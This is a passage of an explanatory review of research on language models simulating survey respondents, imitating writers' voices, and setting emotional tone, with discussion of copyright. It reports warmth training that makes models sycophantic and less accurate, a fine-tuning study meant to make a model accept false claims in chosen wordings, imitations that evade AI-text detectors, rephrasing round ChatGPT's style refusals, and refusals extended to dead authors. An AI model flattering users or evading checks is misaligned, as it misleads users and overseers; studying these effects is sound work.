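Newer models have done worse on broader tests. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with real people's answers to ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The prompt listed a respondent's traits, such as age, sex and education, and asked for either one answer or a probability for every answer.

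When asked for probabilities, the models could reproduce the overall distribution of American answers quite closely. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models predicted individuals' answers better than simple statistical predictors, including a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same traits. They built these predictors from half of the respondents and tested them on people from the other half.

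On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model only matched it, and a standard regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table scored 38.8%, while the models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when they gave a single answer.

The comparison slightly favors the lookup table, because the table needs real answers to the questions under study. A researcher who has those answers has less reason to simulate them. But the comparison still shows that a plausible answer from a simulated nurse in Ohio contains no special insight into real nurses there.

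Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers each trait explained. Their measure, η² (eta squared), is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if the group fully determines it. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, the figures are about 10% for real people and 60% to 69% for the models.

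To picture the difference, take two groups of equal size whose average answers lie $d$ within-group standard deviations apart. Then

$$\eta^2=\frac{d^2}{d^2+4},\qquad d=2\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}}$$

An η² of 1.5% corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations between two groups, and an η² of 67% to a gap of about 2.85. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the more trusting group will be more trusting than a random person from the other group 57% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. The real survey had seven political categories and three possible answers, so this is only an illustration.

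Banks are an extreme case. The median increase in η² on the American questions was between about 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the form of the answer. If the true value were 5%, an increase of 8 points would widen the gap from 0.46 to 0.77 standard deviations, which is still a sizeable error. More capable models did not reliably avoid it. On both surveys, Sonnet exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Haiku did when they gave probabilities.

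Such errors could easily mislead a company or campaign that wants to know which group to address. With single answers from Sonnet, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times its true size on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one, and Sonnet picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% and 72% of cases, respectively. On one question about whether the government should provide for everyone, the answers of real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, but those of Sonnet's simulated people differed by 74.

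### Too little disagreement within a group

Other research finds that simulated members of a group are too much alike, an error usually called flattening. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied it in *Large language models that replace human participants*, using open-ended questions and 3,200 people. They covered 16 identities, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. They then had four models from 2023 speak as members of each group.

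The models' answers varied less than the human ones on nearly every measure. In a hundred responses to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions on the researchers' scale. Raising the temperature did not solve this. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

The answers often resembled an outsider's imitation more than a member's own account, most consistently for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When prompted to answer as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 began its response about immigration by saying that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

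Wang and colleagues attribute this to how identity appears in training text. People rarely state their identity when they write, and text that mentions blindness may come from a sighted writer. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore imitate sighted people writing about blindness as well as blind people. A name that suggests an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants than the label "Black man" did, presumably because names appear more often than labels alongside text that people wrote themselves.

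Their explanation of the lost variety is less convincing. They say the next-token penalty favors the most likely text, but that penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare opinions. All four of their models had also been through post-training, which tends to reduce variety.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) separates the two causes by testing the same model before and after post-training. Ziaei gave models descriptions, about 60 words each, of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. She then divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human ones, so a ratio of 1 means the two have the same spread. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's. In Tulu 3, an assistant built from that base model, the ratio was 0.59 after the first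 stage of post-training, while accuracy had risen by only 0.9 percentage points. Later stages restored very little of the spread.

The loss was also uneven across countries. The base model had nearly the same ratio for Western countries as for the others, but after the first stage of post-training, the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the rest.

Ziaei then fine-tuned Tulu 3 on survey answers. Accuracy on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. It ranged from 0.87 for Britain to 0.11 for Nigeria. She calls this compression of a group towards a single stereotype "consensus collapse". When asked how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, the fine-tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents. Real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10.

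These figures use the model's single most likely answer for each respondent, which could exaggerate the collapse. But sampling at a temperature of 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers, so the model had come to put nearly all its probability on one answer per respondent. Taking 5% of the answers from a different, untuned model raised the overall ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on held-out data, though Nigeria's ratio was still only 0.36.

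Best guesses about individual people always vary less than the people do. Ziaei estimates that perfect guesses from her descriptions would have a ratio of about 0.31, so an overall ratio of 0.50 is not surprising for a model trained to guess well. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya are below even 0.31. However, her test used only six questions, all in English.

### How a simulation can be too uniform and too divided

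Wang and colleagues and Ziaei mainly use "flattening" to mean too little disagreement within a group, while others use it to mean too little difference between groups. Chen and colleagues present their finding as the opposite of flattening, which is true only in the second sense, because a simulation can make conservatives both too similar to each other and too different from liberals.

One error can cause the other. η² is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, so it rises when people within each group become more alike, even if the group averages stay the same. In the two-group version of the bank example, halving the spread within each group would raise η² from 1.5% to 5.7%. Raising it to 67% this way would require shrinking the spread to about 9% of its real size.

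Always giving the most common answer also changes the averages, and can exaggerate a difference or erase it. In the town with the high street, it turns shares of 60% and 40% into 100% and 0%, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. If the real shares were 80% and 60%, both would become 100% and the gap would vanish.

That probably explains much of the evidence, but not all of it. Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated differences when the models gave a probability for every answer instead of choosing one. In those cases, the models must have overestimated how much the groups' opinions differ.

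The amount of detail in a persona description also affects how much simulated groups differ. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated people from several countries with four models and three kinds of description. Differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size when the prompt gave only the country, and 14% to 59% when it gave a long profile of personality, beliefs and lifestyle. When nationality is the only information about a person, it almost inevitably determines the model's answers. The long profiles added many other traits, but the researchers had drawn these without regard to country, so some of the flattening came from the study's design.

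The long profiles usually came closest to each country's real answers on the standard distance measures, even though they reduced the differences between countries the most. A researcher who chose a method by those measures alone would probably pick the one that made the countries most alike.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* by Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) also found that richer descriptions made simulated people more alike. Adding education, decision style and background to age and gender reduced the average distance between personas in one Qwen model's activations by about a third. The richest descriptions reduced it by about 60%. In a set of marketing predictions, personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts.

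Studies disagree about whether models understate or exaggerate differences between groups. da Silva and colleagues also used the World Values Survey, but divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by combining seven characteristics, including country, sex, age and employment. In 52 tests of unmodified models, the groups differed too little in 43 and too much in nine. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerated the differences almost everywhere on the same survey.

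The two teams used different models and questions. Da Silva and colleagues looked at combinations of traits, while Chen and colleagues looked at one trait at a time. Some of the 687 groups may also be small enough to differ by chance, which would make the real population look more divided than it is. It isn't clear how much of the teams' disagreement these factors explain, because nobody has yet run both analyses on the same simulated answers.

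Both teams find that models often get the pattern wrong. da Silva and colleagues ranked pairs of groups by how much their answers differed, in both the simulation and the real data. The median correlation between the two rankings was about 0.06, close to zero. Giving every group the same overall distribution of answers was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 tests.

### Training on the distribution of answers

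Fine-tuning can target the whole distribution of a group's answers instead of one answer per person. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built the SubPOP dataset for this purpose, with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each consisting of a group and its distribution of answers. They trained base models with LoRA to minimize the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's.

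This penalty is large when the model assigns little probability to an answer that many people give. If 60% of a group answers yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 99% receives a penalty of 1.18, while one that gives it 50% receives a penalty of only 0.02. Training therefore discourages the model from always giving the majority's answer.

Suh and colleagues measured error by how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. With the best prompt, Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.138 on questions about new topics, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.094. On the General Social Survey, which was not in the training data, the error fell from 0.160 to 0.096. A smaller model improved about as much for age groups missing from its training data as for the groups it had trained on.

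The fine-tuned model also learned to respond to the group named in the prompt. Before training, naming a different level of education did little to bring its predictions closer to the answers of people at that level. After training, its predictions varied with education much as real people's answers do, including at four levels that were not in the training data.

The error is still about three times the error between two samples of real people, which is 0.031 on the new topics. Suh and colleagues estimate that even 25 times as much data would lower the error of one of their models only to 0.07. They also leave open whether the method works for combinations of traits, such as young conservative women.

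Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, address combinations directly. Their method, PARADE, trains a separate LoRA adapter for each value of each trait, such as one for women and one for each country. To simulate a group $g$, it adds up the weight changes for that group's traits:

$$\Delta W(g)=\sum_{(d,v)\in g} w_d\,\Delta W_{d,v}$$

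Here $d$ is a trait such as age, $v$ is its value, and $w_d$ is a learned number that sets how strongly the trait counts. A shared adapter, trained on random answers, teaches the model only the answer format. With two sexes, five age groups and ten countries, training a separate adapter for every combination would take 100 adapters, but PARADE needs only 17, one for each trait value, plus the shared one.

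PARADE's best result was with Ministral 3 8B on the World Values Survey, where its KL divergence was 52.8% lower than that of the strongest competing method. It did almost as well on combinations of traits that were missing from the training data. Its accuracy in predicting individuals' answers was 47.7%, slightly below the best competitor's 49.4%, as one would expect from a method that improves the spread of answers rather than the best guess.

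On a second collection of surveys, PARADE did worse than a prompting method that writes a backstory for each respondent. The same model had a KL divergence of 4.02 with PARADE and 2.89 with the backstories. Adding up separate effects may also miss effects that appear only in combination, for instance if religion changes women's views on a question but not men's. Cao and colleagues warn against using such simulations to infer what an individual believes or to make high-stakes decisions.

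Training models toward a country's typical answers helped less. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models on German or Mexican survey answers, and the models' combined score for accuracy and group differences fell slightly on average. The Mexican training moved the models closer to the average Mexican answer but didn't help them reproduce the differences among Mexicans. They also trained one small model on SubPOP, and it remained weakest at reproducing the pattern of differences between groups.

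Both SubPOP and PARADE train a model to choose among fixed answers. The earlier work on survey fine-tuning found that such training can leave a model's free-form replies unchanged. Neither team tested open questions, where Wang and colleagues found that models often answered like people outside the group.

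## Imitating an individual writer's voice

A request to "write like Daniel Dennett", the American philosopher of mind, can mean three things. The person may want text that sounds like Dennett, whatever it argues, text that expresses his views, in any wording, or a prediction of what he would say about something he never discussed. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, so each needs separate evidence.

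A test of style has to keep the subject fixed, because readers would otherwise recognise Dennett by his interest in consciousness. The model writes its own version of a passage it has not seen, working from a summary, and readers or authorship software compare it with the original. Testing whether the model reproduces the author's views requires someone who knows the work and can check each claim against what the author published and when, since people change their minds. If the author has never addressed a question, the model's answer can be checked only if the author answers it too, without seeing the model's attempt. For a dead author, the nearest substitute is to train a model on the earlier books and test whether it predicts the views in the later ones.

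### The Dennett model

In an early experiment, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the better ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five for each question.

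Twenty-five experts on his work picked out his answer 51% of the time. They would have scored 20% by guessing, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than his. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

Experts mistook one of the model's answers for Dennett's about half the time, but each question included four model answers. On average, each model answer drew about 12% of the experts' choices, compared with 51% for Dennett's own.

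Fooling an expert also doesn't show that the model predicted what Dennett thought. Some of its answers matched his style but not his views. Dennett was best placed to judge, since he could say which answers he would have endorsed. He died in 2024, so he can't judge a stronger model's answers.

### Fifty authors and their imitators

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which tested imitation of writers' style but not their opinions. People and models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney.

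The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. Three of them imitated each author, for $75 an excerpt and with no time limit. Their instructions contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style written by doctoral students of literature, and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt, based on a real passage.

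In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the humans. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each passage, and the copy learned to write the passage from that description. Since the description supplies the subject matter, the copy mostly learns style. The researchers excluded the passages they had based the test on from the training data, and checked that the results did not repeat the author's text word for word.

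The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine-made, without knowing which was which. No MFA writer judged a pair that included their own excerpt. The judges compared each pair on quality and stylistic fidelity, and saw the author's original passage only when judging fidelity. They made 10,920 judgments in total. The table shows the odds ratios, with the share of pairs in which readers chose the machine's excerpt in brackets.

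| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, stylistic fidelity | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, stylistic fidelity | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio of 8.16 does not mean that readers preferred the machine eight times out of nine. If they choose its excerpt in 74% of pairs, the odds of choosing it are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85. The odds of choosing the human excerpt are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

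$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs that the machine wins. A share of 74% gives about 8.1, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The formula also reproduces the other three published shares for the fine-tuned models, and the table's shares for the prompted models are calculated from it. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preference for humans over prompted models as six- to eightfold, but humans won only 2.5 to 2.8 pairs for every pair the prompted models won.

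Even with that correction, the reversal is large. The share of pairs in which experts chose the machine's imitation rose from 29% to 74%. Their verdict on quality was much closer, at 58% (confidence interval about 52% to 63%). *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), a University of Michigan interview about the study, distinguishes good writing from a particular author's voice and says some voices are harder to imitate than others. Several of the writers said afterwards that they were no longer sure they could recognise AI text.

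General readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement on fidelity was 0.10 for prompted text and 0.26 for fine-tuned text, compared with 0.58 and 0.54 among the experts. Thousands of judgments show clearly that general readers preferred the machine's text overall, but this preference is a poor predictor of what any one of them will like.

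### How much the reversal proves

With both groups of readers pooled, the fine-tuned models won more than half the comparisons on fidelity for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. More training text did not improve the results. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only raw text, which would need a good deal of human planning and editing to become a novel.

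Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, so the thousands of judgments in the comparison covered just 30 machine-made texts. One unusually good or bad excerpt could have changed an author's result considerably. Besides the training, the two conditions differed in size, since one used three models and 50 authors and the other used one model and 30 authors.

The human writers also had less to work from. They saw 20 passages, plus whatever they had read before, while the fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author published. The human writers were imitating someone else for $75, and even a good novelist may write well below her best under those conditions. The study did not ask readers whether they preferred a model's imitation of an author, such as Salman Rushdie, to the author's own work.

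An excerpt of 450 words can show rhythm and wording, but not whether a voice holds up over a whole book. Choosing what to notice is also part of a writer's voice, but both sides worked from detailed summaries that already contained those choices.

The models date from 2024, so the poor results of prompted models may not hold for current ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues point to a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and preferred the AI passage 54% of the time. That margin is narrow, and the quiz measured general preference rather than likeness to an author.

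### Why the detectors failed

Pangram, the AI-text detector that did best in Anand and colleagues' comparison, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, presumably one text out of 30. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any of the human excerpts at the threshold the researchers used.

Pangram rarely flags text from base models, so it probably detects mostly the habits that a model acquires in post-training. Fine-tuning on one novelist's complete works probably overwrites many of those habits. If so, Pangram's failure to detect the fine-tuned model's text has little to do with how good the imitation is, and a model fine-tuned on a mediocre author might escape detection just as well.

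Chakrabarty and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the readers' change of mind. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect before fine-tuning and practically none afterwards. Even combined with two other features of style, it explained only about a quarter of the effect, so most of what the experts disliked about the prompted text remains unidentified.

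When a detector doesn't flag a text, a publisher or teacher can conclude at most that the text lacks the default assistant's style, which someone can remove for $81.

### Writers nobody has heard of

Most people who want a model to imitate a writer want it to imitate themselves, and they have only a few emails to give it. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models from 2024 and 2025 could imitate a writer from a few samples, using news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 people. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write that text in the person's style. They used only prompting, reasoning that few people have enough text for fine-tuning.

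A program trained on the authors' real texts judged each new text by naming the five people most likely to have written it. The table shows how often the right person was among the five when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the imitations. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time for news, about 3% for email and 5% for forums and blogs.

| | Author's real text | Imitation with five samples | Summary only, no samples |
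|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Email | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Forums | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |

The high score for news is weak evidence of imitation. Without any samples of the journalist's writing (last column), the model's text was still attributed to the right journalist 87.7% of the time, because journalists cover different topics and the summary revealed the topic. Adding samples raised the score by less than five percentage points. Email is better evidence, since the samples doubled the score. For blogs, the samples more than doubled the score, but it was still less than half the score for the bloggers' real posts.

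A second program checked whether the imitation and the original text had the same author. With samples, it classified them as having the same author for about 96% of emails, 50% to 66% of forum posts (depending on the model), and only 17% to 21% of blog posts.

Wang and colleagues then gave the models ten samples instead of two, which changed little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. On email, the right author was among the top five 36% of the time, down from 69%, perhaps because samples on one topic show a narrower range of a person's habits. Supplying the first few dozen words of the real text made the continuation more likely to pass GPTZero as human, but did not reliably make it more like the author's writing.

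Only software scored these imitations, and no people attempted the same task. A skilled writer given five posts by a stranger might also fail to fool software trained on the writing of a hundred bloggers. These scores are therefore hard to compare with the results for famous authors, where the model only had to outperform another imitator.

### What fame adds

The contrast between novelists and bloggers partly reflects the difference between fine-tuning and prompting. Experts judged that prompted models imitated famous authors badly too, and *Catch Me If You Can?* did not try fine-tuning. The experiment with novelists gives some reason to hope that a fine-tuned model could imitate a blogger with ten years of posts. That experiment also found that more text did not help, but even the least prolific of its novelists had published whole books, so it does not show that five emails would be enough.

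Fame probably helps in other ways. Wang and colleagues note that public figures leave a lot of text on the web. A model's pretraining data may include a novelist's books, along with reviews and parodies that show what is distinctive about them. Kang and colleagues describe a model as writing as if it had picked a plausible speaker. The name "Hemingway" narrows that choice immediately, while five blog posts of about 320 words each leave many possible speakers. When the evidence is this weak, post-training pulls the model back to its default assistant persona.

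A name can also lead a model to the wrong features. *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors — unless it's Mark Twain*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a project by Gabi Kirilloff and Claudia Carroll. Even for Twain, ChatGPT's sample sentence has the narrator stroll along the Mississippi near "the sleepy town of St. Petersburg", where Tom Sawyer lives. Twain's own sentence describes a river "turned to blood" with a solitary log floating in it. Only the imitation depends on its setting to be recognizable as Twain.

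OpenAI has begun testing Writing Style, a ChatGPT feature for ordinary writers. Users noticed it in early September 2026, according to the technology site Stuff, though only some had access. It lets ChatGPT "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps", which include email, messages and documents. The wording suggests that ChatGPT looks up samples of the user's writing and puts them in the prompt, much as Wang and colleagues did. Judging by their results, it would write decent emails but unconvincing blog posts, though newer models may do better.

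A tool that imitates its user's own voice might spare them the sameness that AI editing can bring to their writing. The user's consent seems clear because they asked for the imitation, but if the tool learns from their inbox, it also uses messages from other people who haven't agreed to this.

### Refusals and borrowed names

Dennett agreed to the project, which Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel describe in an earlier paper as a cooperation with him. They also discuss the legal and ethical questions that such digital replicas raise. The later paper with the ten questions advises researchers on the author's permission and on the danger of "counterfeiting" a person. Most authors whom people imitate with a chatbot never hear about it, so the companies that run the chatbots have been deciding for them whether to allow it.

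The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reports that an audit of five chatbots, released by the publication No Latency on 15 July 2026, found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July, it was refusing to imitate dead authors too. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Direct Requests To Copy an Author's Style* quotes the first report, by Ars Technica, which tested requests for living authors including J.K. Rowling and Amy Tan, and dead authors including Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. When asked to imitate Stephen King, ChatGPT declined to copy his "exact style" and instead wrote an original opening with small-town dread.

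OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions, so outsiders have had to guess at the rule. ChatGPT told a tester for Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* that Agatha Christie's works were still under copyright. The Next Web infers that the rule now depends on whether an author's work is in copyright, but that can't be the whole rule, because Dickens died in 1870 and his novels have long been out of copyright. A chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is also weak evidence of company policy, and OpenAI's published specification of model behaviour from the previous December had no such rule for text.

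Engadget found the refusal closer to a disclaimer than a firm no, since ChatGPT went on to offer a story with the qualities Christie is known for. Hajdari points out in *Copyright win* that a user may still get the imitation by describing the style without naming the author. Other companies' assistants responded differently in No Latency's audit. Perplexity refused to imitate living authors, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats about originality, and Gemini complied without them.

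In the same year, Grammarly, which sells writing-assistance software, used the names of real writers in its "Expert Review" feature. A name on a piece of advice suggests that the person endorses it, or at least that it reflects what they think. If they had no part in it, they have a grievance even if none of it sounds like them. ChatGPT's imitation of King raises the opposite problem, because it could copy his style without using his name.

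The two wrongs can also occur together, since a text that carries a writer's name and convincingly imitates her style could lead readers to think she holds opinions she rejects. When the Dennett model wrote in his style without his views, it produced text that could mislead readers in this way if it were published under his name.

### Whether a writer should own a style

American copyright law protects a writer's expression but not their style. A novelist may write like Hemingway as long as she doesn't copy his sentences or come so close that a court finds her text "substantially similar" to his. An AI imitation can infringe in the same way. Otherwise, it is as lawful as a human pastiche, and the legal dispute is now over the copying of writers' work to train the model.

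Chakrabarty and colleagues, including Jane Ginsburg of Columbia Law School, argue that training a model on a book differs from a person reading it because the developer has to copy the book. Whether the copying counts as "fair use" depends on four factors, and they consider its effect on the market for the original the most important. The US Copyright Office has warned of "market dilution", in which machine-made books crowd out the human ones that the model learned from, but admitted that this reading of the law is "uncharted territory". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted the market dilution argument in principle.

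Chhabria expected dilution to hurt unknown writers most, since readers who want Agatha Christie would go on buying Agatha Christie. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results suggest otherwise, because readers liked imitations of authors whose books sell because of their distinctive voices. The experiment doesn't really show that, as the famous authors didn't take part in it. Readers preferred the machine's writing to work by talented writers early in their careers, which fits Chhabria's worry about newcomers at least as well.

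A right over style itself would go further than any of this. The case for it is that a voice may take decades to develop and may be most of what a writer has to sell. Human imitators were never much of a threat, because good ones are scarce and slow. Robert Brauneis, a law professor quoted in the reports on ChatGPT, says that imitation has never before been so good and so cheap. In the University of Michigan interview, consent is the central issue, and compensation also comes up. An enforceable right would let authors license their style or refuse to.

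A legal right over style would conflict with the way literature works. Writers learn by imitating, and a court could not define where a style begins and ends. Thousands of people now use Hemingway's short declarative sentences, including some who have never read him. A right broad enough to stop a machine from using them would threaten human authors too, unless the law treated the same paragraph differently depending on whether a person or a machine wrote it. It might also suppress parody, and the heirs of dead authors could use it against critics. Advice from the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, shows how easily a restriction on machines can become a restriction on people. According to The Next Web, the guild tells writers not to have AI imitate another author's style or voice.

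Narrower rules could address much of the harm. A rule about names would cover false endorsement without restricting style. Chakrabarty and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on one author's books to produce imitations should not count as fair use. General training could, provided the developer blocks non-parody imitations of individual authors. ChatGPT's refusals are roughly the kind of block they mean, and they concede that users can get around such blocks by rephrasing. A ban on single-author fine-tuning would also be hard to enforce, because the fine-tuning costs $81 and detectors miss the result.

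They also suggest making fair use depend on a prominent label that says a machine wrote the text. This would leave everyone free to use any style and let readers decide whether they mind. The experiment can't predict how many would mind, because none of its readers were told which texts were machine-written. Some might also buy the labelled book anyway because it was cheaper.

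## Setting the emotional tone

Emotional tone is the mood a text conveys. It can change while the voice stays the same, as it does when a writer is cheerful in one letter and sad in the next. Tone also differs from sentiment towards the subject, since a critic can pan a restaurant cheerfully. Empathy is different again, because it means recognising what the reader feels. A nurse can do that in a flat voice, and an advertisement can be jolly without doing it at all. A sad reply doesn't reveal a feeling in the model, since it shows only that the model gave sad words a high probability, as it would when continuing a sad novel.

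Most research on tone concerns warmth, which combines a friendly tone with signs of empathy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's text leads users to infer good intentions, and sycophancy as affirming a user's beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

In principle, a model can be warm without being sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give the example of a team lead who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. A reply can acknowledge the frustration and still point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The main question about tone is whether models do this in practice, because a developer who asks for friendlier wording rarely wants different facts.

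### One fact in three tones

Take the sentence "The village clinic will close on 30 June, and the next one is 12 miles away." Here are three invented versions of it:

| Tone | Version |
|---|---|
| Gloomy | "On 30 June the village clinic closes, and after that there is no other for 12 miles." |
| Cheerful | "The village clinic is open right up to 30 June, and the next one is only 12 miles away!" |
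| Angry | "They are shutting the village clinic on 30 June and sending everyone 12 miles to the next one." |

The gloomy version keeps every claim and adds none. The cheerful one keeps the date and the distance, but a hurried reader could miss that the clinic is closing. The word "only" also adds a judgement about the distance. To sound angry, the last version blames an unnamed "they", although the clinic may be closing because its one doctor died.

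De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) automated this kind of rewriting in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to reword 191,817 factual claims in five ways, one of them emotional, without changing what each claim asserted. A second model rejected about 8% of the results but seems to have missed some that changed the claim. In one published sample, the claim that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, lost the city and became "Texas is the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan".

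They then tried to make a model more likely to accept false claims in one kind of wording only. They fine-tuned Llama on 15,000 claims labeled true or false, and gave mistakes about false claims in the chosen wording only 30% of the usual weight. When they targeted emotional wording, the average probability of accepting a false emotional claim fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57, instead of rising. When they targeted authoritative wording, the probability for false emotional claims rose to 0.64, so the training also affected a wording they had not targeted. Mistral 7B did respond to the emotional target. Llama was barely better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, so its results are weak evidence about stronger models.

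### How precisely developers can set a tone

Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, tested whether a prompt can make a model's text express a particular emotion. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now very old OpenAI model, 40 factual and 40 open questions and asked it to answer each one with anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise in turn. A classifier then labeled the emotion in each of the 480 answers. The score is 1 if the label always matches the requested emotion.

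A plain instruction scored 0.738. Adding six examples by one human author, one per emotion, gave the best result, 0.785. But badly chosen examples were worse than none. Six by a different author, answering a different question, scored 0.645, and six written by a model scored 0.605. The model also copied emojis and hashtags from examples that contained them.

With the best prompts of each type, about 98% of the factual answers were correct. When an answer was wrong, the emotion had tended to replace it. For example, when asked for the chemical formula of table salt, the model wrote that it was sad because it didn't know. Fine-tuning on 96 examples gave an emotion score of 0.743, but only 90% of the factual answers were correct and the prose was repetitive. However, 96 examples are too few for a fair test of fine-tuning.

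Controlling the strength of a tone is harder than naming the tone. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector to adjust how "relationship-seeking" Llama 3.1 70B is, meaning how much it uses humour, simulates emotion and appears personally interested in the user. One unit of steering raised a judge model's rating by 2.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10. An equivalent change in prompt wording raised it by 0.78 points in GPT-4o and 1.83 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

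Steering was also harder for users to undo. When a simulated user asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the prompted models' ratings moved by about 4 points, while the steered model's moved by less than 0.25.

### Models trained to be warm

In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies more warmly without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-weight Llama to GPT-4o itself, and compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

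The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.43. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.24 points when it expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness had no clear effect. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

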